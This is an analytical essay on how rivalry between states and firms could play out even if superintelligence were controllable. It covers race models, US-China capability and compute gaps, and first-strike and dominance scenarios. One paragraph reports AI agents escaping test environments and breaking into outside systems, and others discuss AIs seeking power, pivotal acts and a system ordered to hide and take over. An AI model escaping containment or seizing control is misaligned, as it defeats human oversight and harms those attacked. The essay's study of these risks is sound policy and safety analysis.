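# Rivalry between states and firms once superintelligence can be controlled

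## What controlling a superintelligence would and would not give

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but several companies in the United States and China are trying to, and the field of AI alignment studies how to get such a system to do what people want. If that research succeeds, several states and firms might each own a superintelligence that obeys them, but they would still be rivals. Competition between them could lead to war or to one power dominating the others. It could also lead people to let their AI make decisions they would rather make themselves, because a competitor had already done so and was moving faster.

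The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the first essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, defines superintelligence as AI that is far better than any human expert at basically every mental task that leaves room for improvement. It need not be as powerful as AI could possibly be. A controllable superintelligence reliably follows the orders of its principals, which may be people, firms or governments, and lets them correct or stop it. In practice, a system may have more than one principal. For example, a customer types the request, the company that trained the model decides which requests it will serve, and a government can pressure the company.

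People use the word "alignment" for two things. An intent-aligned system does what its principal wants, while a value-aligned system does what is good for people generally, whoever gives the orders. If a minister tells each to find a way of switching off a neighbouring country's power grid, the intent-aligned system looks for one, while the value-aligned system refuses unless the attack would somehow be for the best. Rivalry would probably be less dangerous in a world of value-aligned systems, since they would refuse to take part in the most harmful acts.

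Many people who work on the subject nevertheless expect the order-following kind to come first. Customers pay for a system that does the job they give it, and a defence ministry is unlikely to buy one that may overrule the minister. Obedience is also easier to test. A developer can check whether a model did as it was told, but there is no agreed test for whether it did what was good for humanity, and the people who would have to write one disagree about what is good. An obedient system with a flaw will also still accept an order to stop, whereas a system built to pursue a slightly wrong description of the good may resist repair. This expectation could turn out wrong. Developers already train their models to refuse some orders, so real systems mix the two kinds, though the developer decides the mix.

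Assuming that a superintelligence can be controlled is optimistic, because today's methods for aligning models are imperfect. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that over a single summer, OpenAI's agents, which were well short of superintelligent, escaped their test environments, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over a German software wiki as a message board. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity. There are therefore good grounds to doubt that anyone will solve the control problem, but it is still useful to know how much a solution would achieve.

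### Three levels of human control

Suppose two generals at war have equally good AIs that obey them perfectly. Each AI plans its side's campaign, reports honestly and stops when told to. One general would like to halt for an hour to consider whether the next strike is wise, but she does not dare, because the enemy's AI would keep going and an hour may be enough to lose the war. So she approves what her AI proposes, and after a week she is approving plans she has not read.

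Her AI has never disobeyed her, so she has the first level of control, at which the AI obeys its principal. She lacks the second, at which the principal can choose restraint without rivals ruining her for it. The people of her country may lack the third, at which the public has a say in what principals do. The question is whether the first level brings the other two, or at least makes them easier to reach.

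Game theorists would call the generals' position an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own. Either general loses by pausing alone, even if both would be better off pausing together. Formal models of AI races build on the same idea. A more obedient AI does not free a general to pause, because she would still lose by pausing alone.

Carlsmith defines the alignment problem in a way that excludes most of this. He uses "loss of control" only for cases in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet. If people voluntarily let AIs run the companies, the courts and the armies, that does not count as loss of control, although he points out that it would make any later rebellion much more effective. Success, as he defines it, requires that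 some humans have safe access to the main benefits of superintelligence, but not that they use it well, so a totalitarian regime with bad aims could meet that condition.

Carlsmith's definition of solving the alignment problem also does not require that a careful developer be able to keep pace with an extremely incautious one. Making a system safe takes extra time and resources, which researchers call the alignment tax, and a developer who has to do a lot of this extra work may fall behind one who skips it. Carlsmith accepts that solving the problem in his sense is therefore not enough on its own where competitive pressure is strong and continuing.

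He also gives the main reason for hope, which is that the owner of a safe superintelligence could use it to help with the transition to advanced AI, including by improving governance, coordination between the actors, and the safety of the next generation of systems. Nearly every actor has a reason to avoid losing control of its own AI, so information about the risks and shared safety techniques might persuade even a reckless developer to take more care. If so, the first level of control would help actors reach the other two.

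How much a superintelligence would help rivals cooperate depends on what the people controlling it want and whom they trust. A superintelligent adviser might draft a better treaty than any diplomat, but a general would still have to believe that the other side would keep it. The adviser would be just as useful for winning the rivalry. The alignment researcher Seth Herd has argued that rivalry between the owners of obedient systems could end in catastrophe. A ruler whose AI can replace soldiers and officials also depends less on the consent of people at home.

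### The rivals at the end of 2026

A few American firms lead in AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier leaders in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. The Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Alibaba (which makes Qwen).

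Most estimates put Chinese developers six to nine months behind American ones. Dan Wang gave that range in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind (CAISI 2026).

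Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the gap briefly seemed to have closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten two leading American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding. But a government assessment, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that the model performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tests, which included developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). The two results are compatible because building the visible part of a website and breaking into a computer are different skills. The cyber result probably matters more for a contest between states.

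Measuring the gap in different units also causes confusion. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That figure may be right even though China Daily is a state newspaper. Closing a 3 percent gap in test scores can take anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year, depending on how hard the last few points are to gain. By late November opinion had shifted again, and Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) described a lag of up to nine months. Six to nine months is a fair working estimate for overall capability, but it rests largely on models the public can use, and a firm's best model may be unreleased.

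Open-weight models add a third group of actors. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or "weights", so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing firm Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If that lag lasted, a capability that only one firm had would be widely available about four months later.

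Governments back the firms and increasingly take the lead themselves. Washington restricts the export of advanced chips to China and tests Chinese models. Federal agencies have also accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which here means training their models on the output of American ones, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. Analysts told her that this was not the only explanation for China's progress. The Trump administration made new threats in response to the release of Kimi K3 and the wider Chinese advance, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

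Beijing puts pressure on its own developers too. It limits their use of chips from the American company Nvidia because it wants them to buy Chinese ones, and Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that the heads of Chinese labs cannot forget what the state did to Jack Ma, the technology entrepreneur caught up in its 2020 regulatory campaign. It is therefore an open question in both countries who the principal of a superintelligence would be. A firm might build it, and a government might take over giving it orders.

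### Compute, and why agreements tend to start with chips

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. A developer with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments at once and deploy more copies of the finished system. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. The company has an interest in saying so, because it competes with Chinese labs and favours export controls, but few in the field would disagree much.

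The gap between the United States and China is much wider in compute than in model quality. Wang puts the American advantage in compute at roughly seven to one, and Parrack puts it at about nine to one. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States hosted nearly three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025. Carnegie expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on clusters in 2026. By comparison, Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion across three years, according to the think tank Brookings.

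A ninefold advantage in chips speeds up research less than ninefold, because research tasks often have to wait for one another. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is close to what would happen if speed grew with the square root of compute. The number of AI workers a country can run grows roughly in proportion to its chips, so if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run something like nine times as many, in offices or in its armed forces.

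Agreements usually focus on chips because they are physical. Anyone who obtains an algorithm or a set of weights can copy it in moments, but only a few factories in the world make advanced AI chips, and running a large number of them takes a building with a power supply that is hard to hide. A government can count the chips and the buildings, and it can block chip sales, as the United States already does.

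Control over chips gives imperfect leverage. More efficient training gets more out of each chip, and Parrack warns that the American lead is close to illusory if a rival can distil the leading models or steal their weights. China also has plenty of electricity, which American data centres run short of. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, according to Freedom Frequency. Wang still thinks that Chinese chips are at least a decade from coming close to the best American ones.

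### What to ask, and in what order

Whether control over AI is enough depends first on whether the rivals are in a race at all, and on what each would gain or lose by holding back. If holding back is already in each rival's interest, a general can take an hour over a decision, and much of the difficulty goes away. If it isn't, the next question is how bad the outcome could get. One state or firm might turn a lead of some months into lasting dominance. If none does, people might still stop making the decisions themselves once their rivals had handed theirs to AI, and decades of competition might favour values that people would reject, even if every system obeyed orders.

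An agreement is worth making only if at least one of those answers is worrying. The parties would then have to work out what to limit, how to check each other's compliance, and how long the agreement can hold as the technology improves. A party that detects cheating still needs a way to deter it, so they would also have to ask what would make promises between rivals credible and whether AI systems could help. Finally, a treaty binds governments, but the public will have a say only if something also restrains the firms and rulers inside each country.

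## Working out whether the rivals are in a race and what each gains by restraint

In a race, each side gains by moving faster than it would alone, even if all end up worse off. Whether two rivals are in a race depends on what they could win, what they could lose by hurrying, and what they know about each other. There are several models of this for AI. In most of them, the danger of hurrying is that an AI escapes control, so some of their results may not hold once AI can be controlled.

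### Two models of a technology race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a level of safety effort s between 0 and 1. Safety effort slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

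A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety effort slightly is more likely to win, but its win is also more likely to cause a disaster. These two effects balance in equilibrium. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that fraction exceeds 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is larger when their capabilities vary more. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity increases. It rises with μ, because cutting corners rarely changes who wins when teams differ a lot in capability.

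Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
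| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take that risk. When every team's capability is known to all, even the strongest team cuts its safety effort if the runner-up is close behind. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, however, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

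In this model the team with the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for a race between two states. The state that is ahead is more likely to win, and a given lead helps it more when the race has a higher decisiveness, m. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62 percent of the time if m is 5 and 99 percent of the time if m is 50.

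Danger generally rises with decisiveness, because rivals are tempted to cut corners only if a small gain in speed is likely to change the result. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Openness leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to drop their precautions if they learn they are close. In one set of simulations with high enmity, openness was safer than secrecy until decisiveness (m) reached about 6, and more dangerous above that.

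Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. American spending then rose steeply, and the project went ahead with its first test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the model, but it cannot count as a test of the model because they chose it as an illustration.

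### The same models with an obedient AI

In both models, safety effort protects against the winner's AI going wrong. If the AI is controllable however hastily its developers work, the chance of disaster is 0 at every level of s, and safety effort only slows a team down. Every team would set s to 0, and the most capable team would usually win. The models' conclusions about disaster would no longer apply.

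They become useful again if s stands for the time people spend on decisions. A general who reads her AI's plan before approving it is slower than one who does not. The disaster is then an order that the AI carries out faithfully but that somebody would have stopped if they had had an hour to think, such as a strike on a misidentified target that widens a war.

A hasty decision will usually lose only part of what the winner would otherwise gain. Suppose that giving people no time to decide loses, on average, a fraction k of that gain. The original model has k = 1. For two fully hostile teams that know nothing about capability, with μ = 1, solving for the equilibrium again gives s = 1.5 − 1/k, where s is the share of the maximum time that each team gives to human decision. This share is half at k = 1, a quarter at k = 0.8, and zero if k is two-thirds or less. So competition could remove people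 from decisions more completely when the AI is controllable, because each side has less to fear from haste.

Enmity and decisiveness have the same effects under this reading, where decisiveness means whether an hour's delay can lose the war. Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which the loser's carelessness adds to the danger. Both states then take less care, because each one's caution partly benefits its rival. Delegated military decisions probably resemble these races, because a hasty strike by either side can start a war, whoever has the better AI.

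The results about information are harder to apply here. In the models, rivals can observe each other's capability but have to predict each other's safety effort. A government can estimate how many chips its rival has, but would find it much harder to learn whether the rival's generals read the documents they sign.

### A worked example

The main possibilities fit into a game between two states. Each can keep people making decisions or delegate those decisions to AI systems. In each cell below, the first number is the row state's payoff and the second is its rival's. The numbers are invented.

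| | Rival keeps people deciding | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep people deciding** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Delegate** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Delegating gives a state more whatever its rival does, since 8 is more than 6 and 3 is more than 1. Both states therefore delegate and get 3, although each would have got 6 if neither had delegated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The popular argument for racing to build advanced AI is that we would like to stop, but if we don't build it, they will. This argument has the same form, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post that rejects it.

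**A risk that delegation destroys both.** Suppose that any delegation, by one state or both, has a chance q of ruining both states, which gives each a payoff of 0. Delegating alone is then worth 8(1 − q) on average. Mutual restraint is worth 6, so if q is at least 1/4, neither state gains by delegating alone, and keeping people in charge in both states becomes an equilibrium. Mutual delegation is still an equilibrium too, because a state that put people back in charge while its rival did not would face the same risk and get 1 instead of 3 if they survived.

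With two equilibria, each state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If q is 0.4, a state does better by holding back as long as it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. That threshold falls to one in three if q is 0.5, and rises to certainty if q is exactly 0.25.

Making AI controllable pushes q towards 0. Once q falls below 1/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, so solving the control problem removes this reason for restraint. That doesn't justify leaving the problem unsolved, because if q is 0.4 and the two states don't trust each other, both delegate anyway and get 1.8 on average, instead of the 3 they would get with a controllable AI.

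Disobedient AI is only one source of q. The arithmetic would be the same if a state that delegated alone provoked its rival into a ruinous war, or if two obedient systems escalated a crisis faster than anyone could stop it. Control would therefore remove only part of the shared danger. The temptation to delegate alone is worth only two points in this example, so restraint would also hold if a government valued human judgement enough to rate that outcome at 6 or less.

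**Detecting cheating.** Now suppose that q is 0 and the two states have agreed to keep people deciding. Each has a chance d of detecting the other's cheating early enough to respond, and the response leaves the cheat with 2. The expected payoff from cheating is then 8(1 − d) + 2d, or 8 − 6d, which is no better than the 6 from keeping the agreement once d is at least 1/3. This threshold also depends on how much the cheat keeps after the response. If a state caught cheating could still keep 5, d would have to be at least 2/3. If it could keep more than 6, even certain detection would not remove the gain from cheating.

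Suppose that neither state can catch the other cheating in time, but they face the same choice repeatedly, and each learns after every round what the other did. Each keeps people in charge until the other delegates, then delegates in every later round. Cheating gains a state 2 points once and loses it 3 points in every later round. If w is the weight that a state gives to the next round compared with this one, the later losses add up to 3w/(1 − w), which equals the gain when w is 0.4 and exceeds it when w is higher. The weight reflects how patient a government is and how likely it thinks another round is.

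This can fail if one move can be final. A state that delegates alone and wins for good collects 8 in every round, and its rival can't retaliate. If the move has a chance f of being final, restraint holds only when w(1 − f) is at least 0.4. A fairly patient government, with w = 0.8, would keep to the agreement as long as it thought a sudden move had at most an even chance of settling the matter permanently.

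*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for races where rivals can observe each other well. Good monitoring keeps the early stages calm because each side can see that the other is far from the finish. When one side gets close, the other may deploy a system that isn't ready rather than lose everything. The paper recommends combining monitoring with a way to share the prize.

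In the worked example, a modest amount of sharing would be enough. If a state that delegated alone had to give its rival slightly more than 2 points, keeping people in charge would be the better choice whatever the rival did. But a state that had won for good would have little reason to give anything up.

### Whether self-interest favours restraint

Several recent papers argue that racing is bad for the racer, so even selfish, shortsighted governments have reason to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues on these grounds that two states could each adopt a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, racing makes a state faster, but if that state wins, its AI has a 15 percent chance of escaping control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and if control is lost, both states lose C, which can be much larger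 than 1.

The formulas make a mutual pause stable once C reaches about 1.6, if the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about how to build a superintelligence. In the same case, a state would pause while its rival raced only once C reached nearly 9. Between these thresholds, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

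A gap between the states makes agreement harder in one respect. If one state has a modest lead (0.1 on the model's scale), it would join a mutual pause once C reached 0.4, but the laggard would join only once C reached 2.8. With a large lead, there are values of C at which the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a more hopeful result about laggards. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it first catches up.

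This case for a moratorium depends entirely on the risk of losing control. If the AI is controllable, racing speeds a state up and has no downside for it, so neither state has a reason to pause, whatever the value of C. Even with the risk included, it is unclear whether any government rates C highly enough. Roussel and colleagues point to rising concern, including polls and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. That shows governments have noticed the danger, but signing a declaration is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present. Two of the seven are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

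More of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) still holds. The paper assumes, as advocates of an American crash programme do, that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, racing exposes a state to three dangers. Its rivals might go to war to stop it, it might lose control of what it built, and whoever commanded the system could escape every check on their power at home.

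Given these dangers, they conclude that each state would hold back if it believed the other would, which they call a trust dilemma. It has the same structure as the worked example with q above 1/4. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to swap the last two, judging by the text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, which is why they expect imperfect monitoring to be good enough.

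Two of the three dangers, war and the concentration of power, do not require a disobedient AI, so they remain even if the control problem is solved. War would restrain governments more, because it threatens the ruler who provokes it. Concentrated power mainly threatens citizens and political opponents, and the president or chief executive who would hold it may consider it an advantage. With a controllable AI, the trust dilemma therefore depends mostly on fear of war and on whether decision-makers are accountable to the people whom concentrated power would harm.

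Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how a small difference in risk can decide whether a state builds superintelligence. Suppose the United States could build one with a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and thought there was a 20 percent chance that China would build one if it did not. If American leaders regard both outcomes as equally disastrous, they build. Perfect control would remove the 10 percent risk and strengthen the case for building. The example leaves out the risk of war, which would have to be substantial to reverse the decision.

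Research at the think tank RAND is mixed. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in one model and accounts for states' beliefs about costs and timelines. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation to the game could create conditions for cooperation. Misuse and proliferation would remain dangerous with obedient systems, and might become more so, because an obedient system would also obey someone who stole it.

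*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a race without assuming any risk of disaster. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. Because effort spent on alignment slows the growth of capability, each country cuts alignment to the lowest workable level, and both deploy AI faster than people can check what it does. The result is the same if time for human decisions replaces alignment in the model, and making AI controllable does not change it.

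However, the formula assumes most of that conclusion. In this model, a country's alignment effort affects only its own capability, so the country would cut that effort just as far if there were no rivalry (ψ = 0). The model establishes that governments which value only capability will neglect everything else. Catalini and colleagues suggest that governments might behave this way because defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while misalignment is a future one. The model cannot show whether Washington and Beijing actually think that way.

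### Whether the United States and China are racing

The political scientist Graham Allison has no doubt that the United States and China are competing. He places AI at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", a contest between a ruling power and a rising one, and he thinks the United States can win. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also treats the race as real and likely to intensify. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first.

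Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Allison and disagree in their October paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find that so far only Washington seems to be describing a race to superintelligence. China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as though it were trying to reach it first. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China, which would be odd during a race. Much of the lobbying about a race comes from American technology companies, which stand to benefit if the government believes it is in one.

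Some of this evidence is weak, because a government that was racing might well keep quiet about it. South Africa built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals, because they did not know how far it had got. A superintelligence programme would be harder to hide because of its data centres. There are also signs of ambition on the Chinese side. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence alongside the company's investment plan, although this is company strategy rather than government policy.

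The two sides are partly talking about different things. Allison describes a rivalry over AI in general, and the chip controls, the accusations of distillation and the reaction to Kimi K3 leave little doubt that one exists. Rendall and colleagues deny the narrower claim that both governments are trying to reach superintelligence first. Their argument on that point is the stronger one for now, though they accept that Beijing may feel forced to race if Washington keeps insisting that Beijing is already racing. American firms would still compete with one another if China dropped out.

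Rivals have raced on false beliefs before. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it discovered that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount. The build-up continued anyway, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

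How much it would help to correct a false American belief about China depends on whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by delegating to AI whatever it expects the other to do, so persuading Washington that Beijing was holding back would not change what Washington does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, so correcting the belief could be enough to stop the race. Controllable AI moves the rivals towards a prisoner's dilemma, unless the danger of war or a good chance of detecting cheating prevents this.

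## Whether one state or firm could turn a lead into lasting dominance

A state has far more to lose by holding back if its rival's lead could become permanent. In the game between two states, both stopped holding back once a single move was likely enough to be final. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage, one that would let a single actor dominate all the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the leader must be able to keep its position indefinitely. Technical leads often don't last that long. For example, the United States' monopoly on atomic bombs lasted only four years after 1945.

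Winning may also harm the winner. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a state could be almost certain to defeat any rival and still risk its own cities or lose the trade the rival would have brought it. Delaney reserves the term "overwhelming strategic advantage" for a position in which a state could win with almost no losses. A government with only a decisive advantage might choose not to use it.

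### Why obedient systems might still lead to a first strike

Seth Herd starts by assuming that alignment works. Like many others, he expects that the first systems to match people at general intellectual work will follow orders, partly because the people running AI projects enjoy having power and prefer their own values to an average of everyone's.

The owner of the first such system could try to use it to stop anyone else from building one, which AI researchers call a pivotal act. Herd doubts this will happen. If AI improves gradually, an early system cannot do anything as neat as disabling all the world's advanced chips at once. Its owner would have to hack rival projects' computers and then monitor everyone, and the attempt could fail or start a nuclear war. Company executives may not have the nerve. A government is more likely to try, but also more likely to cause an escalation if it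 does.

If nobody stops other states and firms from getting superintelligence, the number of owners grows. Eventually one of them tells its system to hide, improve itself and take over. The system might build robot factories that build more factories, underground or away from Earth, until it has a weapon its rivals cannot stop. Herd thinks surprise favours the attacker so strongly that whoever strikes first probably wins. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with more players joining all the time.

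The chance that some owner gives that order rises with the number of owners. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner independently has a 1 percent chance per year of giving it. With five owners, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent in any year and 63 percent over 20 years. With 50 owners, it is about 39 percent in the first year.

Critics found a tension between Herd's claims that the owner of the first system would find it hard to stop the others and that whoever strikes first wins. If the first strike wins, the first owner could have stopped the others by striking. If stopping them was hard, a later attacker would find it hard too, and would face better-armed opponents. A weaker version of the argument could survive if a pivotal act is possible early on but bloody. Careful owners would then put it off, and the one who finally acts would be the one who minds the bloodshed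 least. In that version, the danger comes mostly from that owner's character, and less from any general rule that the first strike wins.

The term "pivotal act" also covers two different aims: taking permanent control of the world, and preventing anyone from doing so for the next few years. The second may be much easier, particularly if several owners attempt it together.

Another objection is that few kinds of conflict favour attack so heavily. Biotechnology comes closest, because releasing a pathogen is easier than protecting everyone from it. One such weapon would be enough to make Herd's argument frightening. But an attacker who wants to rule afterwards also has to survive the attack and defeat the remaining forces, so biotechnology gives more reason to fear mass death than lasting dominance.

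Every owner would also have superhuman advice. If an order would end in ruin and cooperating would serve the owner better, an honest system would presumably say so. This should prevent many blunders, but it would not prevent a strike that would benefit the owner, because an honest adviser would report that too.

After hearing the objections, Herd concluded that people might survive for a time with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments. Nine states have nuclear weapons and none has destroyed the others, which offers some encouragement. One commenter suggested that additional nuclear powers may even strengthen deterrence, because everyone else tends to unite against an aggressor. Herd does not expect the arrangement to last indefinitely unless the systems find ways to coordinate that no human has thought of. He hopes the first leaders to consult a superhuman system will understand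 the danger, declare a moratorium on further systems and share the benefits of their own system.

In an invented example, five owners who each carry a 1 percent annual risk have a 37 percent chance of getting through 20 years together. Cutting each owner's risk to a tenth of that would raise the chance to 90 percent. This suggests that the reasons for keeping the number of owners small also support reducing what any one of them could gain by striking.

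### Pulling ahead in software

A lab could leave its rivals behind by automating its own research, because each improvement in its AI systems would then speed up the next. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this process an intelligence recursion. It would turn a short delay into a wide gap in capability. If research ran at ten times its present speed, China's average lag of seven months would amount to nearly six years of progress at today's rate, and at a hundred times, 58 years.

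In the online discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, guessed that a six-month lead during very fast recursive self-improvement might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also thought four times as fast and were much cleverer. A critic who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027* argued that, over the past century, a 20-year lead in military technology was roughly enough for a small country to beat a large one, or 40 years if 20 seems too few. Six months at a hundred times the normal speed would amount to 50 years of progress.

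That comparison assumes that weapons and factories speed up as much as research does. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects them to lag because somebody has to validate discoveries and manufacture products. He also thinks superintelligence will come in many small steps and arrive in some fields years before others, so there would be no single moment when one side could impose its will. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, likewise expects several powers, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and hardware is slow to expand.

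A state or firm that has fallen behind might also steal the leader's model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that companies cannot currently prevent a determined state from taking their models, and that an AI strong enough to defeat a country that has today's systems might not defeat one whose systems were only slightly behind. Theft would get harder as recursive self-improvement continued. The critic in the exchange with Davidson noted that a lab staffed by AI has very few people to bribe, and that breaking into a more advanced system's computers would be difficult. A stolen model also needs chips to run on, and China has far fewer than the United States.

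The early months are therefore the best time for a state or firm that is behind to catch up. If it doesn't, the leader could plausibly end up far ahead in software, including in cyberattack and military planning. Whether that amounts to dominance depends on what the leader can do about its rivals' weapons and how quickly it can build its own.

### Disarming a nuclear rival

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to dominance by force. People who expect AI to give one side a decisive advantage generally think it would also overcome that obstacle. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which describes this view and competing ones, mentions cyberattacks that could leave a rival completely unable to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues list other fears, such as AI that could locate every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or missile defences that stopped every missile.

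The political scientist James Fearon, whose view they also report, thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Delaney agrees that overcoming them would be very hard. A state can keep its nuclear command systems off any network, and a swarm of tiny drones sent to jam missile launchers would probably miss some. An attack that disabled 95 percent of an arsenal of 600 warheads would leave 30, enough to destroy most of a country's large cities.

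However, an attack can be tempting even if it might fail. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. If π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking, the gain from success must be at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Leaving I aside, the gain must be at least D when π is 50 percent, but only a ninth of D at 90 percent and about a hundredth at 99 percent. Better AI could therefore raise π enough to greatly reduce the required gain while a strike was still unsafe.

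The same paper argues that a race to advanced AI is worse than a nuclear standoff because the loser has no second strike. It assumes that the winner dominates the loser in every field. But a state that loses the AI race and keeps 30 warheads still has a second strike, so the conclusion holds only if AI lets the winner prevent that strike, which Fearon and Delaney doubt.

Fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if no such strike were possible. Rendall and colleagues warn that states would be quicker to fire in a crisis. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, a foreign government that expected the United States to use its lead to end that government's sovereignty might think it worth risking nuclear war to prevent this.

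### Growing past everyone else

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone, by getting much richer. Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger.

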